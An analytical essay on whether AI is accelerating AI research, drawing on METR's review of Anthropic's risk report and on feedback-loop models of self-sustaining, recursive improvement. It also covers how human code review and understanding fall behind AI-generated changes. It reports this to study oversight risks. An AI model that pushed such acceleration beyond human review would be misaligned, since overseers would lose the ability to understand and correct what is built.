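In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

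According to thezvi, two later system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models, give estimates of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also says that the company's measures show no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and that the model is far from able to replace its research staff. This is compatible with METR's findings, since 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration is less than a doubling. However, the August statement compares Anthropic's research with what people would achieve without AI, while METR compares it with a period when people already had AI assistants. If those assistants were useful, the total benefit of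 AI is larger than the increase since October 2025.

### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. The table compares their answers with those from a separate METR (2026) survey of AI use.

| Respondents | AI tools | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, published in May 2026 | AI tools in general | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times |
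| The same survey | AI tools in general | Speed of their work | 3 times |
| 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Mythos Preview | Output | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, a few months before October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Productivity | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Most capable internal model | Productivity | About 12 times |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated it as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions, and had noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

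Even if the employees are right that their own work is twelve times as fast, overall progress could have sped up much less. Suppose half the time needed to produce the next model goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes to things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. The total time falls to 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54 percent, of what it was, so the next model arrives about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the model would arrive only twice as fast.

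People may also count work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic reports that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to make them. Measured by time saved, this is a large gain, but the fixes were worth less than four years of research because nobody would have spent that long on them. This is probably one reason respondents to METR's survey reported a larger change in speed than in value.

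Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter way to interpret such claims. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up in return for four hours of work from each employee for every hour they now work, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below four.

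### More code, but how much more research

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

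The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed. If an engineer has Claude write a program that she could have written in the same time, the share rises but the work takes just as long. The amount of code per engineer is a better measure because it shows that engineers produced more, though some of the extra code may be unnecessary.

Kwa (2026) estimated the effect of eight times as much code on research, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. He tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. As a simplified illustration, if 1 percent more code yields about a third of a percent more research (an elasticity of one third), then eight times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2).

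Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is especially doubtful. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree. Researchers' output is also only one factor in how fast models improve, so doubling it may not double the pace of progress.

### Assistance and autonomy

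Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. AI helps here with implementation, while people still choose many of the ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

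Another of Anthropic's measures seems to show much more autonomy, though under human supervision. In September 2026, the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Because people supervise this work, the index doesn't measure research without them, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A year earlier, 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks, mostly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a rating of the company's research and the other is the engineers' account of their own tasks.

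If METR is right about the size and main cause of the acceleration, people directing capable assistants made progress much faster without any system running the whole research loop by itself. This is evidence against the view that a large speedup requires full autonomy. It doesn't show that narrow tools would have been enough, because Anthropic's assistants are general models that can write code, trace faults and suggest experiments. A company with only kernel optimizers and data searches would still have needed people to implement most new ideas, the work that Anthropic's researchers say AI sped up.

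## Whether narrow tools are enough for acceleration to sustain itself

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year, but the company was also adding researchers and chips. Acceleration sustains itself only if progress would keep speeding up with those inputs held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition for this that has no term for generality or autonomy, so narrow tools could meet it in principle.

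### The condition

An elasticity measures the strength of each link in a feedback loop. It is the percentage change in the link's output when its input rises by 1 percent.

1. Research adds to algorithmic efficiency. How much it adds in a year depends on how much research people do and on how efficient algorithms already are. Earlier discoveries may help with new ones, or people may already have found the easy ones.
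2. If efficiency doubles, the yearly addition must also double to keep growth at the same percentage. That corresponds to an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.4, the addition rises by only 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32), so growth slows. With an elasticity above one, growth speeds up.
3. AI adds a second route. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. If 1 percent more efficiency makes models 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises the yearly addition by 0.8 percent, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
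4. The two routes add up. In this example the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so growth slows unless people supply more labour or chips. If the 0.8 in step 3 were 1.4, the sum would be 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and acceleration would sustain itself.

Without AI, the sum has been well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there takes ever more research. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee a sum above one, because an automated lab could run out of good ideas faster than its models improved.

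*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold by a different route. It divides how much a gain in AI capability helps later research by how much harder the next gain has become, then multiplies the result by the share of that help that survives testing and reaches the next system. Gains grow from one round to the next if the product is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. For example, if AI's potential help is 1.5 times the added difficulty, the product is 1.2 when 80 percent of the help survives and 0.75 when half does.

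That share can be high even when many people are involved, if they test and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous system whose results fail their tests. Autonomy therefore matters only through its effect on how much useful work is adopted. Human review could become a bottleneck as the volume of work grows, even if it isn't one now.

### What a narrow acceleration would look like

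Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones enter their condition for acceleration to sustain itself. A lab's models could keep getting better at making training efficient while hardly improving at law or nursing.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, efficiency gains have to keep carrying over to them. Suppose the sum of the loops is 1.2, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.5 percent. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.7, so algorithms accelerate but broad capabilities don't. A shortage of data on practical work could cause this weakening.

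The paper describes narrow acceleration as more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though it calls the clean division between the two a strong simplification. Narrow gains could spill over into other areas. For example, a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

In this model, "narrow" covers anything that helps improve algorithms, which may include writing code, reading papers and judging which experiments are worth running. A general research agent that knew nothing outside AI would count as narrow. The result supports the view that acceleration can sustain itself without an AI that can do everything, but it doesn't show that kernel optimizers and data searches would be enough.

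### Why improving some components leads to a spurt

Tools such as kernel optimizers improve only parts of an AI system. To model this, Cunningham and colleagues split the training algorithm into two components with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Both have to run, so the total compute is the sum of what each uses, and overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose both start at 1, which makes A one half, and AI improves only A₂.

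| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Compared with the start | Effect on A of a further 1% gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2 times | None |

A tenfold gain in A₂ makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no gain in A₂ can more than double it. The last column shows one of the elasticities in the feedback loop. It starts at one half and falls towards zero, so a loop that was strong enough to sustain acceleration at first soon becomes too weak to do so, and progress stalls after a spurt. It stalls sooner if the component accounts for a small share of the resources used, as with Google's kernel, which accounts for roughly 5.3 percent of training time.

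This limits each tool more than it limits a collection of them. If a second tool also made A₁ ten times as efficient, the whole process would be ten times as efficient. Now suppose training has 20 components with equal costs, and tools make 19 of them ten times as efficient. Training then costs 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 times as much as before, so it is about 6.9 times as efficient. The unimproved component now makes up more than a third of the cost, and further work on the other 19 can raise the total gain to at most 20 times.

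A collection of narrow tools can sustain acceleration only as long as the tools can speed up whichever step is the current bottleneck. If new architectures remain expensive to verify, the bottleneck will shift toward the work that narrow tools do worst.

In a small test of how soon such gains run out, METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared its spending with that of human contributors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Based on interviews, people needed an estimated $2,500 or so of labour for each 1 percent speedup, but their returns declined less. The agent's results come from a single run, and a newer model might get further.

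### How strong the loop is now

To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors, whose product must exceed one.

- The return to research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. This factor is 6.5.
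- The effect of capability on research. Nobody has measured this directly, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.154, so each index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

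Most of the known errors make this figure too high. Anthropic's fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. The calculation also combines staff reports about one model with the index gain of another. But the authors see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they list puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year across all of AI development, instead of threefold for pretraining alone. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Counting the recent rapid growth in labs' use of computing for coding agents would raise the threshold again. The calibration also dates from September 2026, before METR published its findings about Anthropic in November.

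A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. In the same model, if labour and compute keep growing at their usual rates and the elasticities stay constant, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *s*).

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
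| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's 1.9-fold speedup would correspond to a loop strength of about 0.47 if the pace has settled and AI contributed little before. In that case, Anthropic's progress could stay at about twice its former pace without the acceleration ever sustaining itself. But the speedup could also still be growing. Burtsev makes the more general point that a lab with plenty of staff and chips can progress quickly while its loop is weak, and that a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

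### Compute as a bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but the number of chips stayed the same, the benefit would depend on the extent to which better thinking can substitute for running more experiments.

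One common assumption is that output is the square root of labour times experiment compute, so the two matter equally and can partly replace each other. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives about 3.2 times the output. If they combine like the two components in the formula above, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the output, and no amount of labour can more than double it. In the extreme case, where every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour adds nothing.

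In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out which case is closest to reality. They used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to see how readily AI companies replaced one with the other. The results were inconclusive. Randomly giving teams different amounts of each would be a better but expensive test.

METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" to further progress, according to a passage of its report quoted by The Indian Express. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR reached this conclusion. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to matter at its own labs. In September it wrote that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

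Training compute may be a separate limit, since the largest past gains in efficiency showed up only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing unless compute also increases.

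They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they had.

### Loops through revenue and hardware

So far compute has been an outside input, but AI also helps to pay for it. More capable models bring in revenue or attract investors, and companies spend the money on chips and data. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory of such connected loops and applied it to AI, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their work. If the algorithmic loop has a strength of 0.56, and economic loops through revenue add 0.3 for training and 0.2 for research, the total is 1.06, and acceleration would sustain itself even though no single loop could sustain it. The 0.3 and 0.2 are invented,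 because almost no data exist on these loops.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument about hardware. It describes three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. If better software isn't enough, better chips could make up the difference, and if those aren't enough, more chip factories could. Forethought thinks that once AI has fully automated the work in these loops, the software loop alone is more likely than not to be enough for progress to accelerate, and all three together very likely would be.

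If models improved only at AI research, revenue would do little to sustain the acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, economic output depends on broad capabilities, because customers pay for models that do their work. A lab with narrower improvements would save on training but have little new to sell. Investors could keep the acceleration going for a while, since they already supply most of the money that AI companies spend.

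Spending also complicates the evidence from Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions sceptics who think that spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities, is driving Anthropic's progress. Even if METR is right that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, we still don't know what would happen if Anthropic's compute stopped growing, and we would need to know that to judge whether acceleration can sustain itself.

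Economic and hardware loops are also slow. In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply at most once per round, however much research a lab does. Suppose each round multiplies a gain by 1.2. If a round takes three months, as it might for software, the gain is multiplied by about 4.3 in two years (1.2⁸). If a round takes two years, as with OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, the gain is multiplied by only 1.2 in that time.

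In its earlier paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Forethought likewise finds that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round quickly shrinks towards zero. For hardware, a factory that takes months to make a chip would keep the time per round from shrinking that far, however good the designs became.

Burtsev also considers loops between companies, which learn from each other's papers, software and former employees. Suppose that for each of two companies, a gain leads to further gains 0.7 times its size inside the company and 0.4 times its size through the other one. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above the required 1. The same could be true of narrow tools from different suppliers, as long as gains in one tool lead to gains in others. This would support Drexler's claim that improvement can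 be a property of a whole system of tools.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues in an essay for the blog Noahpinion that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress. He also expects AI to far exceed people in fields where a program can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, and to improve itself autonomously at some point. But he thinks diminishing returns will prevent runaway acceleration unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

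Part of Naam's evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. On tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. They reached 80 percent reliability on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam would have expected 80 percent reliability on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch's index. He acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ.

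The agents have improved since then. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises OpenAI's November update. Agents now complete 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks by themselves, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them.

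These figures measure autonomy, which is weak evidence about the strength of the loop. A researcher who corrects an agent twice during a four-hour task may still save three hours, which strengthens the loop. The figures are better evidence against a fully automated lab in the near future than against self-sustaining acceleration.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from METR's report on Anthropic. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She starts with how much AI must already be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace.

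Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Under the square-root rule, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10 times, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, although METR treats those reports as very weak evidence.

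She then assumes, as a reasonable default, that better AI will keep speeding up researchers, who will then produce better AI sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

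The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square-root rule. It can be roughly compared with a survey in OpenAI's update, which asked 101 of the company's research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its compute. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7 (1/0.6). Under the square-root rule, the compute answer implies a factor of about 1.4 (1/0.7). By the same reasoning, a team whose agents gave it a tenfold gain could give up 90 percent of its people. OpenAI isn't Anthropic, and people may answer such questions poorly, but both estimates are far below tenfold.

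### Where Naam and Cotra part

Naam and Cotra agree that AI already helps research and that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether each further gain in AI capability will speed up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Cotra assumes it will, at least for the next year, while Naam assumes it won't without a breakthrough.

They also start from different companies. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2, which in Cunningham and colleagues' model would make progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. That fits OpenAI, whose version of the capabilities index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.17 times Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the general trend since late 2024. Mother Jones describes the increase at OpenAI as small. Naam's estimate doesn't fit Anthropic, where a speedup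 of 1.9 implies a loop about half as strong as it needs to be.

Even Anthropic's loop would have to double in strength to sustain itself, so Cotra's forecast needs more than the speedup that METR measured. The gain in research per index point would also have to rise, and the staff reports don't clearly show that it has. The multiples that staff reported rose from four to twelve between March and October 2026. If Anthropic's index rose at its recent rate of 29 points a year, it gained about 17 points in those seven months. The gain per point was then about 7 percent, slightly less than the earlier 9 percent and well below 15 percent. But the two surveys used different methods, and Anthropic's index may not match Epoch's exactly, so the gain per point could have risen without these figures showing it.

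The next year of data should distinguish the two views better than the last year's did. If the loop stays at about half strength, Anthropic's pace should level off near twice its old rate, as long as staff and compute keep growing as before. If Cotra is right, the pace should keep rising even if neither grows faster than before.

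## Whether people directing research tools still understand what is built

If AI research keeps getting faster, people will have less time to understand each change before the next one builds on it. Drexler expects people to stay in charge by describing tasks and judging how well their tools perform them. But someone can do both without knowing how the results work or what they do together.

### Four kinds of understanding

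Consider the rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. An engineer might understand four things about it.

- What it does. She can work out which of two machines it would rank higher for a given job.
- Why it works. She can explain why that ranking leaves less capacity unused, and predict when it would stop helping, for example if jobs began to need much more memory.
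- How the whole system behaves. She knows what happens when the rule runs alongside everything else that affects the data centres, including other rules that changed in the same month.
- Why people chose this direction. She knows why Google worked on the ranking rule instead of buying machines with more memory.

People can lose any one of these without losing the others, and they already lacked some of them before AI took part in research. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced network components that many language models later used, but offered "no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work". It is therefore fair to compare what people directing research tools understand with the partial understanding researchers already had.

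### Results that come without reasons

An automated search keeps candidates that score well, even if nobody knows why they do. How much people can work out afterwards depends on what the search produced.

| Result | What it does | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's job-assignment rule | Engineers can read it in a few lines | Engineers can probably work it out from the formula |
| A chip layout from AlphaChip | Designers can see where every block is | The layout gives no reason for any position |
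| A trained language model | People can test it, but only on some of its possible inputs | Mostly unknown |

Novikov and colleagues say one practical advantage of the job-assignment rule is that engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict what it will do. The change to the TPU circuit had a similar advantage because AlphaEvolve wrote it in the language that chip designers use. This advantage is more limited for the attention kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up, which is compiler-generated code that engineers rarely touch.

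A designer can measure the wires in a chip layout and see that two blocks are far apart. AlphaChip doesn't provide an explanation for putting them there, because its choices come from a network's learned numbers. A human expert's finished layout doesn't record reasons either, which is why the researchers who trained a model on expert layouts had to infer the steps behind them. However, a colleague can ask the expert to explain the layout.

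Trained networks are the hardest to understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI companies' staff should have to explain their work to auditors without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand a contribution's design, its code and the process behind it. But even this proposal, which is designed to enforce understanding, would require them to know only as much about the root causes of a model's behaviour as the industry in general knows.

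These examples don't favour narrow tools, because whether people can understand a result depends more on the kind of result than on how general the tool is. AlphaChip is narrow, yet its layouts come without explanations, while AlphaEvolve relies on a general language model and produces code that people can read. When a search improves a training recipe, an engineer may understand every line of the new recipe and still not know why the model trained with it behaves as it does.

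### More changes than people can review

Even readable changes help only if somebody has time to read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

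The company reached the goal in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of the increase may have had causes other than AI. Comparing each developer before and after adopting AI, with company-wide trends removed, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times as many.

Review didn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

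| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares understate the change, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people carefully reviewed more pull requests but a smaller share of the total.

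Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in the code. The measures are also weak evidence of whether developers understand the code. Code review spreads knowledge through a team as well as catching errors, so even if an AI reviewer catches every error, the team ends up knowing less about its own code.

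Suppose a team makes 160 changes a week and has 20 reviewers with four hours each a week for review. If a careful review takes half an hour, their 80 hours are just enough to cover every change. If the number of changes then grows 2.09-fold, to 334, reviewing them all carefully takes 167 hours. With only 80 hours, the reviewers can either spend about 14 minutes on each change or review 160 carefully and leave 174 unread.

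The changes may also get longer. At the company in the study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grows in proportion, a careful review takes 52 minutes and the team can review only 92 changes a week, just over a quarter of the total. Those 92 longer changes contain about as many lines as the original 160. A team that insisted on careful human review of everything would therefore add code no faster than before, even with AI's help writing it.

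AI research shows signs of the same strain. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, people still reviewed most changes but commented less. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. Wordier code could explain some of this decline, since it adds lines without adding anything to discuss.

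Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck at the company. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, some of which its engineers had missed. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

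### Whether people who delegate learn less

Reviewing AI's work also takes skill, and people may lose the chance to acquire it if AI does the work they would have learned from. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done under an Anthropic fellowship. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

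The developers who had used AI averaged about 50 percent, and the others about 65 percent. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or roughly 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 percent. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.738). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a typical developer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those with it.

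The gap between developers who used AI and those who didn't was largest on debugging questions, and people need debugging skills to check AI's code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and fixed them themselves, which probably taught them more. AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

How people used AI seems to have mattered a great deal. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use AI, so the more curious developers may have scored well anyway. Anthropic adds that a quiz taken minutes after the task doesn't show what people learn over months.

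Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asking 54 computer-science students to build a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the students who had used it had little advantage left, although they started from better code.

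Other experiments have mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI did better on a later test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week.

 

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews such trials and points to how participants used AI as a likely reason the results disagree. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help made people perform worse when they later worked without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial with a positive result, the people who gained most had used AI to explain concepts.

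Most of these participants were students or developers learning something new, so the results may not apply to experienced researchers. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about web programming understood their code better whichever tool they used. The risk is greater for newcomers, who can't draw on years of work without AI as a senior researcher can, and who may later have to supervise systems that do work they never practised.

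### Changes that people understand only separately

A team can understand every change it makes without understanding the whole system. Suppose one change makes a kernel faster by rounding numbers more coarsely, and another makes a model learn faster by taking larger steps. Each change passes its own tests, but together they might make training unstable because the larger steps amplify the rounding errors. The engineers who approved the changes could each explain their own without knowing why the training run failed.

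The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of changes. Twenty changes, as many as Karpathy's agent found in two days, form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. At five minutes per test, the pairs would take about 16 hours and all the combinations about ten years. A team can test whether the combination it plans to use works, but that test won't show which changes depend on one another.

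Changes made by people also interact, as Gundlach and colleagues showed when they measured overlapping gains. AI adds to the problem by producing more changes in areas nobody on the team has worked on. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

Software researchers call this loss of understanding cognitive debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a definition of it as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. The debt can build up unnoticed while everything works. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who couldn't understand a bug in AI-written code, so they asked the AI to fix it and then ran their tests. That kept the software working but made them more dependent on AI.

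### When people can do without understanding

Engineers have relied for decades on things they rarely inspect, such as the machine code that a compiler produces from a program. This works because the compiler has a precise job, which is to preserve the meaning of code that people can still read. The same compiler also handles a vast number of programs, so people tend to find its errors.

People can use some results of AI research without understanding how they work, as they do with compiled code. For example, engineers can check whether a matrix-multiplication kernel returns the correct product and replace it if it doesn't. A training recipe or data mixture is harder to check because nobody can write down everything a good model should do. A test score covers only part of it, so people need some understanding of what was built to notice what the score leaves out.

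Mathematical proofs can give stronger assurance than tests. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could comfortably follow. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner later verified the whole proof with Coq, a program that checks every logical step. Mathematicians can trust the result if they understand the theorem and trust the checker. The software that checked OpenAI's rewritten circuits for AMD gives similar assurance.

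Such checks can replace knowledge of how a result works, but people still have to know what the proof establishes. A proof that two circuits are equivalent doesn't show that the original circuit was right for the job. And nobody has a formal definition of an honest or safe language model on which to base a proof.

People can also learn from a system whose moves come without explanations. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched the numbers inside its network for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were less typical of human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions,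 and then tried new positions, on which all four did better.

This is good evidence that people can learn some of what a network has learned, although four players are a very small sample and practice may explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters' better moves also don't prove that they could explain why the moves worked. Extracting the ideas took a research project on a finished system that played a game with fixed rules. An AI company that replaces its models every few months would have to do this much faster.

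### What narrow tools preserve

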